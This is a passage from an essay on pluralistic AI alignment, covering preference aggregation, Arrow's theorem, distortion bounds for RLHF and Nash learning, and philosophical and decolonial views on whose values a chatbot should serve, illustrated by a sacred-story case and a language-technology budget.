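The result depends on which other answers are on the list. Suppose the developer adds nine clumsier versions of B. Everyone likes them less than B, but community 1 still prefers A to all of them, while community 2 prefers all of them to A. A gets nine-tenths of the votes against each of the other ten answers, so its Borda count stays at 0.9. B gets a tenth of the votes against A but all of them against the nine clumsy versions, so its count is (0.1 + 9) ÷ 10, or 0.91. B now ranks first, although nobody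 has changed their mind and 90 people out of 100 still prefer A.

Developers do run this risk, because they usually have a language model write the answers that people compare, and it tends to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but someone has to define how similar two answers are. A measure designed by English speakers might treat two greetings as near-copies because they differ only in a kinship term, even though that term is what matters most to community 2.

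A reward model ranks answers by their true average utility if hidden context only adds random variation of the same kind to every answer. This may be true of people who differ in mood or attention, but it isn't true of two communities that consistently want different things. For such cases, Siththaranjan's team proves that no method of learning from comparisons alone always gets the ranking right, even with unlimited data.

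### When does Arrow's theorem apply?

The clumsy copies of B also break one of the conditions in the most famous result about combining preferences. *MixDPO* (2026) cites Arrow's 1951 work for the claim that no single rule can fully represent plural values. The theorem itself is narrower. It concerns rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce one consistent ranking for the group. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

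- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- How the group ranks X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count fails the third condition. Majority voting can fail in another way when there are more than two options. Suppose three communities of equal size rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking.

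Reward models can do worse than Arrow's theorem requires. Real reward models have to score answers they have never seen, so they rely on features that answers share and can't give every answer its own score. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank answer Y above answer X even if everyone prefers X.

But the theorem doesn't make a fair objective impossible. It doesn't rule out majority voting between A and B alone, because it applies only when there are at least three options. It also doesn't apply if the developer has comparable utilities as well as rankings, since adding up the utilities gives a consistent ranking. And it doesn't prevent the developer from giving each community its own answer, as long as people care only about the answer they get themselves. A developer who cites Arrow as a reason to give up on serving community 2 should first explain why everyone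 has to get the same greeting.

### How much can comparisons get wrong?

Arrow's conditions are all or nothing. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask instead how much average utility a developer could lose by having only comparisons to work with. They call this loss distortion:

distortion = best possible average utility ÷ average utility achieved

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half the utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues consider the worst case over all possible populations. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that each person chooses between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number β sets how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. Under this formula, votes reflect the strength of people's preferences, but only weakly. At β = 10,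 someone who gains 1 from A and nothing from B almost never picks B, while someone who gains only 0.1 from A and nothing from B picks B about a quarter of the time.

The tenfold example fits this scale if A is worth 0.1 to community 1 and B is worth 1 to community 2. A gets about 66 per cent of the votes, though its average utility is 0.09 and B's is 0.10. Choosing A loses little in this case, with a distortion of 1.11.

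Worse cases exist. Suppose that there are many possible answers, and that 4.8 per cent of people gain 1 from one of them and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gains 0.01 from any of the others and nothing from that one. At β = 10, every comparison then comes out even. The minority's answer has about five times the average utility of the others, but if each person votes only once, no method can find it except by luck. Gölz and colleagues prove that this is the general limit. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

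(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

which is 1.08 at β = 1 and 5.0 at β = 10.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a way of answering that no alternative would beat in a vote, rather than giving each answer a single score. Where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as with the three communities, it gives each answer some of the time. When β is large, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning. RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with β when the developer also keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as developers normally do. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the same calculation as a reward model, so the top model could be much less useful on average than one below it.

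The exponential result relies on an extreme mismatch, in which people mostly compared answers that the chatbot hardly ever gives. Haghtalab has since returned to the question with Oko, Ulichney and other colleagues in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, and conclude in their subtitle that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner".

This dispute makes no difference to community 2. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee for average utility, but in the original example it gives answer A every time, because A wins the vote. The proofs also use the same β for everyone. If people in one community answer an outsider's questions hesitantly, or agree out of politeness, their choices look more random, and the formula counts that as a weaker preference.

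Asking each person for more than one comparison would help. Halpern and colleagues explain that with only one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences. In some settings, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population and to optimise for any rule, including maximin. How long people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

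### Tests that serve groups separately

Brodkey and colleagues extend Nash learning to several groups. Their method learns a mix of answers for each group and combines these mixes for people in more than one group. They prove that every group gets the best guarantee Gölz's team found possible, measured against the best fixed mix for that group. If the members of a group share a favourite answer, the group's distortion can approach 1.

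The researchers tested the method on data from 3,369 people who had each rated four coffees. They trained the program on one simulated choice per person, then used the ratings to check the results for six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children. The worst-served group had an average distortion (lower is better) of 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 when the coffees were served at random. Ordinary Nash learning, which learns one policy for everybody, raised average satisfaction but left the worst-served group worse off than random serving did. The differences were small because all the methods had to stay fairly close to an equal mix of the coffees, and the researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at some of the data.

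A second test used six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The worst-group figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a random answer, but the ratings came from a language model playing sixteen characters. Evidence on real cultural groups is thinner. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 7 points in how well a reward model captures a minority's preferences, using two datasets and seven countries. This is useful progress on predicting what groups prefer, though a country is a poor stand-in for a language community.

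### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing a system to reflect or serve several sets of values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024).

An "Overton" pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable. If A and B are two opinions about when a child should leave school, one reply can explain both, and all hundred people will find their own opinion in it. This doesn't work if A and B are greetings. A reply that offers both may also be worse than either, for example when community 2 objects to anyone telling a certain story and community 1 wants to hear it. The *Roadmap* acknowledges that the window is hard to define, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers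 to say who sets the limits and whether those limits silence some populations more than others.

A model may not need elaborate methods to give a range of answers. On *VITAL* (2025), a set of health questions on which people's values differ, instructing a model to cover the range worked better than combining it with several models of particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to cover the range without being instructed to.

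A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. In the example, this is the system that has information about its users, and it scores 100 if it steers well. Current models often steer poorly. Wedgwood and colleagues found that telling a model the user's country brought its answers only slightly closer to local opinion, if at all. Even perfect steering has a drawback that the example leaves out. Halpern and colleagues warn that people who only get answers that suit them hear fewer other views.

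A distributional model gives answers in the same proportions as a population would. In the example, it gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, whoever is asking. Members of community 1 gain 0.9 on average and members of community 2 gain 0.1, for a total of 82. This is lower than the 90 from always giving A, and the gains are much less equal than under maximin. Matching proportions makes sense for simulating a survey or keeping a chatbot's writing varied, but it is a poor way to greet people. The developer also has to decide which population to match. Counting the two communities equally would give A and B even odds, the same as maximin before the multiplication.

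*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows how to train for such proportions by changing the penalty in RLHF so that the odds stay at 9 to 1 instead of rising to 81 or 729 to 1. By the paper's own measure, this improved the match with human preferences by 29 to 41 per cent.

### Serving each community by its own standard

A universalist can accept nearly all of this and still defend a single objective. The objective would be to serve each community by its own standard:

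total = the sum over communities of (weight × how well the community is served, by its own standard)

This is the strongest repair available. It has the same form everywhere, but each community supplies its content. A talking map that hides burial sites, an Irish chatbot for public services and a recording that makes sense only in one spot in Arnhem Land can all score well. M_τ could not do this because it applied the same test score to everyone. As long as serving one community takes nothing from another, nobody has to compare their gains. In the example, giving each community its own greeting is best whether B is worth 1 or 10.

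The repair needs a rule for who belongs to which community. Suppose the chatbot guesses from how someone writes, and is right nine times in ten for both communities. It greets nine members of community 2 and nine members of community 1 by kinship term, so half of the people who get B wanted A. The total is 90, no better than always giving A, although both communities now get the wrong greeting at the same rate. Asking people would be more accurate, but many belong to more than one community. Brodkey's method requires a list of groups before training starts, and blends the answers for anyone in several. A teenager from the river valley who belongs to both communities would then get A on some days and B on others.

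Small communities also have to supply more comparisons per person. The accuracy of Brodkey's guarantee depends on the number of comparisons a group's members supply, not on the share of members who take part. For the same accuracy, a community of 3,000 would have to supply about as many comparisons as a community of three million.

Somebody must then state each community's standard. If six members of community 2 want B and four want A, a reward model fitted to their votes puts B ahead by ln 1.5, or about 0.4, and hard training again turns a narrow majority into a near-certainty. Splitting the community further would solve this for greetings, where each person can have their own. It would not work for a rule that certain stories belong to one family, because such a rule has no force if each user can switch it off. The alternative is for representatives to state the standard, but then it matters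 a great deal who they are and what gives them the authority.

When money is limited, the developer needs a common scale again. Suppose the developer can afford to do only one of the two answers properly. The choice is between 90 and 10, or between 90 and 100, depending on how one community's gains compare with the other's. Neither community's own standard can settle that, because each measures only that community's gains. The developer could avoid the comparison by spending equally per person or equally per community, but choosing between these rules is the same as setting τ and has the same consequences for small languages. If money instead goes to whichever community reports the worst service, communities that mark harshly get more of it.

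Some outputs have to meet two standards at once. When a patient from the valley talks to a nurse through a translator, the valley's standard may call for softening a refusal, while the clinic needs to know that the patient said no. There is only one translated sentence, and steering can't make it both soft and plain. A shared minimum would settle some of these conflicts. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of aligning AI with people's aspirations, argues that developers should put a non-negotiable minimum first and admit that it rules out much of what people actually prefer. But such a minimum is not each community's own standard, so someone has to justify it to the communities that disagree.

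Finally, the objective has to count "no tool" as a possible success. Suppose each member of community 2 would gain 1 from having no chatbot in their language, 0.5 from one that says B and nothing from one that says A. If the developer asks only about A and B, all ten choose B, and the chatbot looks like a complete success even though it gives them half of what they would gain from having no chatbot. Reward models have the same problem, since they learn only from comparisons between answers. Maximin makes it worse if the developer scores a missing tool as zero, because community 2 then looks like the worst-off community and the rule directs all the effort to building a chatbot its members would rather not have.

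Adding "no tool" to the list of options and scoring it as the community does would correct both errors, but other people's gains can still outweigh a refusal in the sum. Suppose a chatbot built from community 2's recordings would give each member of community 1 a gain of 0.1, perhaps out of curiosity about the language, for a total of 9. The ten people who refused lose 0.5 each, or 5 in total, so building the chatbot gives the higher total. To prevent this, the refusal has to be a side constraint instead of a number in the sum.

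## Whose values should a system serve?

If a refusal should stand even when overriding it would increase the total benefit, someone has to explain why to the people who lose out. A formula for adding up gains can't provide that explanation. Moral and political philosophers offer several, which are easier to tell apart when applied to the same case.

In the river valley, the story of how a pool formed belongs to one family of forty. They tell it only to people who have completed a ceremony, usually at about the age of twenty. An anthropologist wrote the story down in 1932, a library later put the notebook online, and a developer trained a chatbot on it. None of them asked the family's permission. Now a sixteen-year-old asks the chatbot, in the valley's language, what happened at the pool. The chatbot can tell the story, refuse, or refuse and say which family to ask.

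### Universal standards and human rights

A universalist wants a chatbot to follow the same basic moral standards in every language, but the chatbot need not give the same answers everywhere. A universal rule against revealing what people said in confidence can cover both test results in a London clinic and the pool in the valley. A universalist can therefore side with the family and add that the developer acted wrongly, whatever developers believe about open knowledge.

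In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubts that any known moral theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, he argues, its supporters couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He looks instead for principles that people can accept even if they disagree about why they are right.

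Gabriel's leading example is human rights. Some people support them because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state or because rights have a good record of preventing harm. He cites work that finds justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

Two rights conflict in this case. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to seek and receive information, which favours the teenager. The family's claim fits less well because the Declaration mainly protects individuals, and the family holds the story in common. The United Nations recognised Indigenous peoples' right to control their traditional knowledge only in 2007. Human rights law permits limits on information to protect the rights of others, so the chatbot may refuse. A refusal would be much harder to defend if the story also explained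 that the pool's water is poisonous.

Gabriel admits that rights against interference have wide support but give little guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. If people have a right only against interference, nobody owes the valley funding for language technology, but if they also have a right to health care they can understand, somebody may owe them an interpreter or a clinic phone line in their language.

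In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), Kush Varshney, a computer scientist at IBM, objects to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights itself. He notes that Anthropic included it in the constitution for its Claude models, and calls it an example of moral universalism that is "subject to coloniality". His objection has some historical basis, because although no country voted against the Declaration in 1948, most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. That is a good reason to re-examine it, as Wiredu would have done, but not to assume it is wrong. Indigenous delegates spent about two decades helping to draft the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and they chose to extend the language of rights instead of abandoning it.

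### Agreement without shared beliefs

Gabriel takes the idea that people can agree for different reasons from John Rawls, who called it an overlapping consensus. The idea seems to suit the pool well. An elder could support a rule against telling the story because the story is sacred, a developer because it is private, and a lawyer because it belongs to somebody.

But people who agree on a principle may disagree about what it requires. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents. The reviewers found that the documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these principles meant and whom they covered. They also found that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. In the valley, the developer and the family could both value privacy and still disagree about the pool, if the developer thinks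 that privacy ended when the library published the notebook and the family thinks it never ends. Gabriel accepts that it may be too early to speak of a global consensus on AI.

Under Rawls's other device, the veil of ignorance, you choose principles without knowing your place in society or your own moral beliefs, so the choice doesn't depend on what people already agree about. You might turn out to be the teenager, a member of the family or a curious stranger. The family can't take back its story once it has spread, whereas a teenager who gets no answer today can still hear it at twenty. A cautious person would therefore probably have the chatbot refuse and say whom to ask, unless someone's life is in danger.

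For AI in general, Gabriel expects people behind the veil to choose safety and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want human control and oppose large gaps between winners and losers. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants, that tested part of this. People who didn't know their own position more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and they stood by that choice on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk did. The veil in these studies hid only people's positions, whereas Rawls's veil also hides their moral beliefs, so the studies are weaker evidence about a dispute over whether a story is sacred.

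Rawls's critics have long complained that a person without convictions cannot judge what convictions are worth. To someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the story may look like just another piece of information. Rawls answered this objection well when discussing religious liberty. People behind the veil don't know which faith they hold, but they know that they may hold one and that it may matter to them more than anything else, so they would not gamble with it.

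A Rawlsian funder would give priority to the worst-off people, who need not be the speakers of the smallest or worst-served languages.

### Justifying an answer to the people it affects

Developers often say that a chatbot should be helpful, honest and harmless. Telling the story is helpful to the teenager and honest about what the notebook contains, but whether it is harmless depends on whom you ask. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that such labels give too little guidance and rest on the wrong kind of justification. They want developers to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it influences, in societies where people hold different values. Varshney makes much the same complaint from a decolonial perspective, asking, "Helpful to whom? Harmless to whom?"

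Gabriel and Keeling instead treat alignment as the fair treatment of claims. People would settle on principles through a fair process, and the system would follow them. The family then has a claim even if none of them ever uses the chatbot. The abstract of a talk, *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, adds the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The teenager's claim to hear the story today is weaker than the family's claim to decide who hears it at all. A claim to know that the water is poisonous would be stronger than either.

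This idea also applies to funding. If a fund can pay for only one tool at a time and two communities need one, always choosing the community with the stronger claim leaves the other with nothing. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims would give each a chance. But someone still has to judge how strong each claim is, and both need and desire are hard to compare across languages.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, raises a problem for anyone who hopes to agree on principles before building the system. He cites findings that in a substantial share of the data used to train models, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either answer. The principle "respect a family's stories" doesn't settle whether the chatbot may name the family, confirm that a story exists, or correct the spelling in a version the teenager has already heard. Gabriel and Keeling think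 that fair processes can produce a complete set of principles that responds to context. But a process probably can't foresee all these questions, so it would need a way to handle new ones, as courts do.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recommends putting less effort into involving people in training and more into making AI accountable to the people its decisions affect. It bases this accountability on that of unelected officials, such as public health officers, whose decisions we usually accept because elected bodies oversee their offices and because they can give reasons that we can challenge. Under this approach, the family in the pool example could demand an explanation, appeal, and have the developer remove the story. The oversight is the weak point, because a valley of 3,000 people has little influence over a national parliament. Giving reasons isn't enough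 either, since colonial administrators also did so. The family would need a right of appeal that doesn't depend on winning elections.

It would be easier for the chatbot to predict what the family would say. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a similar proposal, in which a system models the counterarguments of the people affected, but reports that simulations by current language models fall short of the standards for deliberation and representation on contested moral questions. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas insisted on argument with the people themselves. He has the better case here, because a model of a valley elder would be based mostly on what outsiders such as the anthropologist wrote.

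### What people are able to do and be

Amartya Sen proposed judging people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. A person who is fasting may eat no more than a person who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Similarly, M_τ is zero both for a community that turned down a translator and for one that no developer ever approached, even though only the first had a choice.

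The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes Sen's idea as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of well-being. Martha Nussbaum made it more definite. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, she starts from human dignity and derives a list of central capabilities that every constitution should guarantee up to a threshold. The list includes bodily health, the use of imagination and thought, and affiliation with others.

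Waiting four years for one story doesn't push the teenager below any plausible threshold for imagination and thought. Not knowing that the water is poisonous could push someone below the threshold for health, so in that case the chatbot should speak up. A capability theorist also has to count what the family loses, since adding options for one person can remove them from another. Family members were able to decide who heard the story until the chatbot took that ability away.

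The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports Alison Jaggar's objection that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power. A professor who lists what everyone needs has more influence over the list than a family in the valley. Nussbaum replies that the list is open to revision and general enough for each society to fill in the details. Her reply is fair if people in the valley really can get the list changed.

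The approach has an advantage over theories that rely on what people ask for. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity or hope may become reconciled to deprivation. A community that requests no technology may therefore have learnt to expect none. However, an outsider can use this reasoning, like Quijano's, to dismiss any refusal. Guaranteeing the option and letting the community decide whether to use it reduces that danger, but not for someone who objects to the option itself, as the family objects to a machine that can tell the story.

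Unlike any setting of τ, a threshold requires the funder to first pay whatever it costs to bring each person up to the minimum, even if that costs a hundred times as much for one person in a small community as for one in a large community. The number of people who would benefit affects spending only after everyone has reached the minimum.

### Who gets a vote?

People could also settle the matter by voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers already combine people's judgements, but in ways that are hard to inspect. They think borrowing openly from the theory of voting would make systems fairer, catch more factual mistakes and win wider acceptance. Ideally, everyone a system affects would give input, but in practice the input might come from a representative sample, elected delegates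 or a citizens' assembly.

The result for the pool depends mostly on who counts as affected. If a million chatbot users vote, they may put their curiosity ahead of protecting the story. The valley's 3,000 people would probably protect it, and the family's forty members almost certainly would. A vote can't settle who should vote, because people would first have to decide who may take part in it.

Conitzer's team discusses two changes that could help. One is to give some people's input more weight, for instance because they have more experience. The family's input would then count for more on its own story, although ordinary elections treat all ballots alike. The other is to build separate systems for groups that disagree. The team warns that this may divide people unnecessarily and may not fit existing institutions, and that the systems may conflict with each other.

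Giving each community its own system works well for customs such as greetings, but it is a poor way to protect secrets. If a family controls who may tell a story, its community can have a chatbot that never tells it, but the family loses control as soon as anyone else's chatbot does. Protecting the story requires a rule that binds outsiders, who will want a say in it.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask why democratic decisions should be better than decisions by experts. They argue that the most promising reason is that experts' choices could subject people to illegitimate coercion. Defenders of this argument must show that alignment can coerce a chatbot's users, that this coercion would be illegitimate, that democratic methods would justify it, and that experts couldn't prevent it. In the pool example, the argument looks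 too narrow because the chatbot hardly coerces a teenager by declining to answer, and the people with the most to lose aren't users.

A vote on spending has the same weakness. If a large and a small community share a budget and vote by headcount, the large one can keep all of it. The small community would get money only if voters in the large one were generous.

### Relativism doesn't require tolerance

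Accepting moral relativism may seem simpler than looking for common principles. A common argument for it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, is that it promotes tolerance by encouraging us to understand other cultures on their own terms. On this reasoning, the developer should respect the family's custom because nobody's morality is better than anyone else's.

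The conclusion doesn't follow from relativism, because "we should tolerate other cultures" is itself a moral claim, which for a relativist is true only in cultures that accept it. If the developer's culture treats spreading knowledge as a duty, a relativist has no standard outside that culture by which to tell the developer to give way.

The claim that every morality is as good as any other can mean two things. It could mean that there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank moralities, in which case it gives no guidance on how to act. Or it could mean that all moralities deserve equal respect. That would support tolerance, but it is a moral judgement, which someone has to make from within a morality.

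Relativism doesn't require intolerance either. David Wong, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) lists among relativism's contemporary defenders, combined it with a separate principle that we shouldn't interfere with other people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. The developer could hardly justify publication to the family by that standard. But this objection to publication rests entirely on the added principle, which a universalist could accept just as easily.

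Under relativism, there is no common answer to how a budget should be spent, so a funder can only follow the standards of its own culture. Decolonial critics accuse funders of doing this now.

### What is owed to a language?

Theories of linguistic justice deal with spending more directly. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs thinks that the world needs a shared language and that it should be English, but also that the dominance of English is unfair in several ways. As he explains in *Linguistic Justice and the territorial imperative* (2010), producing a shared language is a joint effort, and native speakers free ride on the people who have to learn it. They also get better opportunities, and the arrangement implies that other people's languages deserve less respect.

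Measures against the first two injustices, such as helping everyone learn English, make English stronger. Van Parijs would therefore restore what he calls parity of esteem by letting each language community "grab a territory", where it may require its own language in public communication and schooling. A valley community that did this could require chatbots in its school and clinic to use its language. English speakers elsewhere might owe part of the cost, since they have saved the expense of learning other languages.

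The theory fits some places better than others. People in the valley learnt English because colonial rule left them little choice, not because they joined a cooperative project to produce a shared language, so "free riding" is too mild a term. Giving a language its own territory also does not help speakers who live in distant cities, and it imposes the language on neighbours who would prefer English. In *Lingua franca and linguistic territoriality*, Van Parijs (2015) answers critics of both the shared language and the territories, and makes some concessions. In a later essay, *Linguistic Justice*, he writes that how well English meets these standards varies greatly with context, and gives former colonies as one example.

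In *Equal Recognition* (2014), the Princeton political theorist Alan Patten argues that a state's duty to be neutral between its citizens' ways of life can require it to give different languages comparable support. A state can do without an official church, but it has to run its courts and schools in some language. If it helps the majority live in its own language, it owes minorities similar help. The support may depend on how many people want it, and it doesn't have to guarantee that a language survives. If people have a fair chance to keep their language and give it up anyway, Patten sees no injustice.

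Suppose a fund has €1 million for two languages, one with 990,000 speakers and one with 10,000, and a clinic phone line costs €200,000 in either. Equal support per person would give the small language €10,000, a twentieth of what the phone line costs. Equal support per language would give it €500,000. A funder following Nussbaum would pay the full €200,000 if people in the small community couldn't otherwise reach a doctor, and nothing for the phone line if one in their contact language already worked for them. Equal support per person can therefore leave a small language with no usable technology, so defenders of small languages have to argue from need, from past injustice or from the value of the language itself.

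Parity of esteem is relevant to the pool, although these theories were not designed to settle what a chatbot may say. English-speaking institutions also restrict knowledge when they seal court records, keep trade secrets and protect what patients tell doctors. If a chatbot followed all of these restrictions but treated the family's rule as a quaint obstacle, it would show less respect for the valley's institutions than for its developer's.

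### Varshney's context-specific values

Varshney thinks that the argument goes wrong as soon as philosophers look for one principle to cover every case. Earlier decolonial work on AI criticised the extraction of labour and data, automation, crude social categories, surveillance and exclusion. He adds moral absolutism, the treatment of one moral outlook as correct for everyone. He finds it in three places:

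- Companies that offer a model only through their own servers decide what it treats as right and wrong, and leave communities little power to change this.
- They start from Western theories that seek universally right actions, outcomes or ideals.
- They train models with explicit instructions, which leaves out moral knowledge that people express in stories, dance, sculpture or ritual.

His alternative draws on Hindu thought, which distinguishes *sādhāraṇa-dharma* (common goods such as truthfulness and not harming living beings) from *viśeṣa-dharma* (what is right for a particular person in a particular situation). A soldier may believe in non-violence and still kill on the battlefield, and a doctor who values truth may lie to spare a patient a shock. Some context-specific duties may be unrelated to the common ones. The right answer about the pool could depend on who is asking, their age,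 and their relationship to the family.

He sets out four requirements for decolonial alignment. Application developers must be free to adjust a model to their community's values. Those values should come from the community rather than be assumed universal. People should be able to express them in forms other than commandments. Communities must be able to afford the process.

The technical part of Varshney's plan relies on low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves a large model unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments to add to it. Communities would make these adjustments and share them in an open library, and a program would choose which ones to apply in each situation. Varshney reports that researchers had demonstrated such a program, but not yet with large language models. If it works, a funder would try to bring the price down to what 10,000 people can afford and manage themselves,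 instead of asking who should get €200,000.

The pool example shows a conflict in Varshney's plan between community control and openness, which he wants almost everywhere. If a model's weights (its internal numbers) are public and contain the story, people in the valley can train their own copy to withhold it, but a stranger can train another copy to reveal it. Varshney also says that the communities' adjustments "must be open", but an adjustment trained on the story, even to protect it, might reveal some of it. The best repair would be to open the general model and let communities keep their own data and adjustments private. That would fit his aim of giving them control, but it would make openness optional.

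He anticipates the objection that people could use open models to do harm. He cites an argument that these models add negligible risk compared with what people can already do, and describes rejecting paternalistic worries as part of decolonisation. That reply depends on what models could do when he wrote, so it gets weaker as they become more capable. People in the valley, like anyone else, would suffer from a misused model.

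Varshney also discusses critics of his choice of tradition, who say that an idealised, tolerant Hinduism obscures the oppression of Dalits (people below the traditional caste hierarchy) and tribal groups, and that Hindu nationalists use decolonial arguments against Muslims. He responds that Hinduism can be separate from caste, and calls the nationalists' version a perversion of both decolonial theory and Hindu thought.

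One of his own examples shows why the criticism matters. In the *Mahābhārata*, the royal teacher Droṇa refuses to teach archery to Ekalavya, a tribal youth. Ekalavya teaches himself in front of a statue of Droṇa and becomes the best archer in the world. Droṇa then demands Ekalavya's right thumb in return, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Varshney tells the story to show that open knowledge is not really open if people must give up too much for it, but the story also shows a customary restriction on knowledge protecting the powerful. The family's rule about the pool may be nothing like Droṇa's, but calling it a custom doesn't show that it is different.

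### Relational ethics

Several decolonial writers begin with relationships rather than rules or individual rights. Gabriel mentions the southern African idea of Ubuntu, that a person is a person through other persons. Varshney lists related ideas from Buddhist, Filipino and Lakota thought and cites Abeba Birhane's work on relational ethics for algorithms.

This approach perhaps explains the case of the pool most naturally. The story is part of how the young and the old in the valley come to know each other, so what matters is how telling it would affect them. Refusing to tell it would protect the family but leave the teenager alone with a machine. Telling the teenager whom to ask would start a conversation, as Bird's recorded tours did. A funder who took this relational approach might likewise spend less on a chatbot and more on paying old people to teach.

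The usual objection to relational ethics is that relationships can be oppressive, and someone in a bad one may need a rule to appeal to. A relational ethicist can answer that domination is wrong because it damages a relationship. That answer works if there is a standard for telling good relationships from bad, and this standard may turn out to be universal. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, for instance, developed Ubuntu into a general theory in which acts are right if they promote harmony between people. Varshney himself notes that some colonised traditions also seek universal theories, so a relational ethic isn't necessarily local.

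### Who designs a neutral procedure?

Decolonial critics can point out that somebody designed every liberal procedure, deciding what the veil hides, whom the assembly represents or which reasons count as reasonable. A philosopher can even carry out Rawls's thought experiment alone. Grosfoguel and Habermas both rule this out, because they demand a conversation between equals.

A designer's choice of voting method can decide the outcome. Conitzer's team gives an example in which 23 people rank three options, and three well-known methods each produce a different winner from the same ballots. If the options were to tell the story, refuse, or say whom to ask, the person choosing the method could have determined the system's answer. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes more broadly between the companies and developers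 behind a system and the people it affects. He argues that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly, yet still serve one group at the expense of another.

Liberals answer that some procedure is unavoidable, because the chatbot will do something when the teenager presses enter. If nobody has agreed on how to decide, the developer's choice stands, which is the least accountable procedure of all. Decolonial proposals also involve procedures. The Zapatistas' "walking while asking questions" requires someone to ask the questions and some way of knowing when they have heard enough. Varshney's plan requires someone to train the program that selects a community's adjustments.

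This answer succeeds, but it justifies less than liberals sometimes want. It shows that a procedure is necessary, but not that the whole world needs the same one or that a developer in California should write it. The critics' best point still holds, as a demand that people who live under a procedure be able to challenge it, change it and, where possible, leave it. LaCroix comes close to this position, arguing that technical design alone can't solve alignment and that institutions have to keep managing it in ways that let affected communities contest how developers set objectives and test systems.

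### What may be universal?

The views differ more about what everyone has to share than about the pool. The last column applies each view to the €1 million fund.

| View | What may be universal | What a community decides | What the language with 10,000 speakers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Rights | How to honour them | Enough to secure a basic right, if that right includes services |
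| Rawls, as Gabriel applies him | Rights and rules for sharing benefits | Its own reasons for accepting them | Priority if its speakers are among the worst-off |
| Gabriel and Keeling | A fair procedure and the principles it produces | Its own claims and its case for them | A share that reflects the strength of its claims |
| Capabilities | Outcomes, as a minimum of real opportunities | Which opportunities to use | €200,000 if the clinic is otherwise out of reach |
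| Social choice | A procedure | Whatever the voting rules leave to it | Anything from nothing upwards |
| Relativism | Nothing | Everything, by its own standards | No common answer |
| Van Parijs | A shared language and equal esteem | The public language of its territory | Support, partly at English speakers' expense |
| Patten | Equal treatment by the state | Whether to keep its language | €10,000 |
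| Varshney | A few common goods, and openness | Most of its values | Cheap tools that it can adjust itself |
| Relational ethics | In some versions, a standard for good relationships | How people should treat each other in context | Money for people as well as machines |

Relativism is the only view in the table that treats nothing as universal. It is also the only one that leaves the family with no argument against a developer who sincerely disagrees with them. Varshney rejects universal morality in general but keeps truthfulness and non-violence as common goods. The decolonial proposals are therefore closer to a short list of rights and a fair procedure than to relativism.

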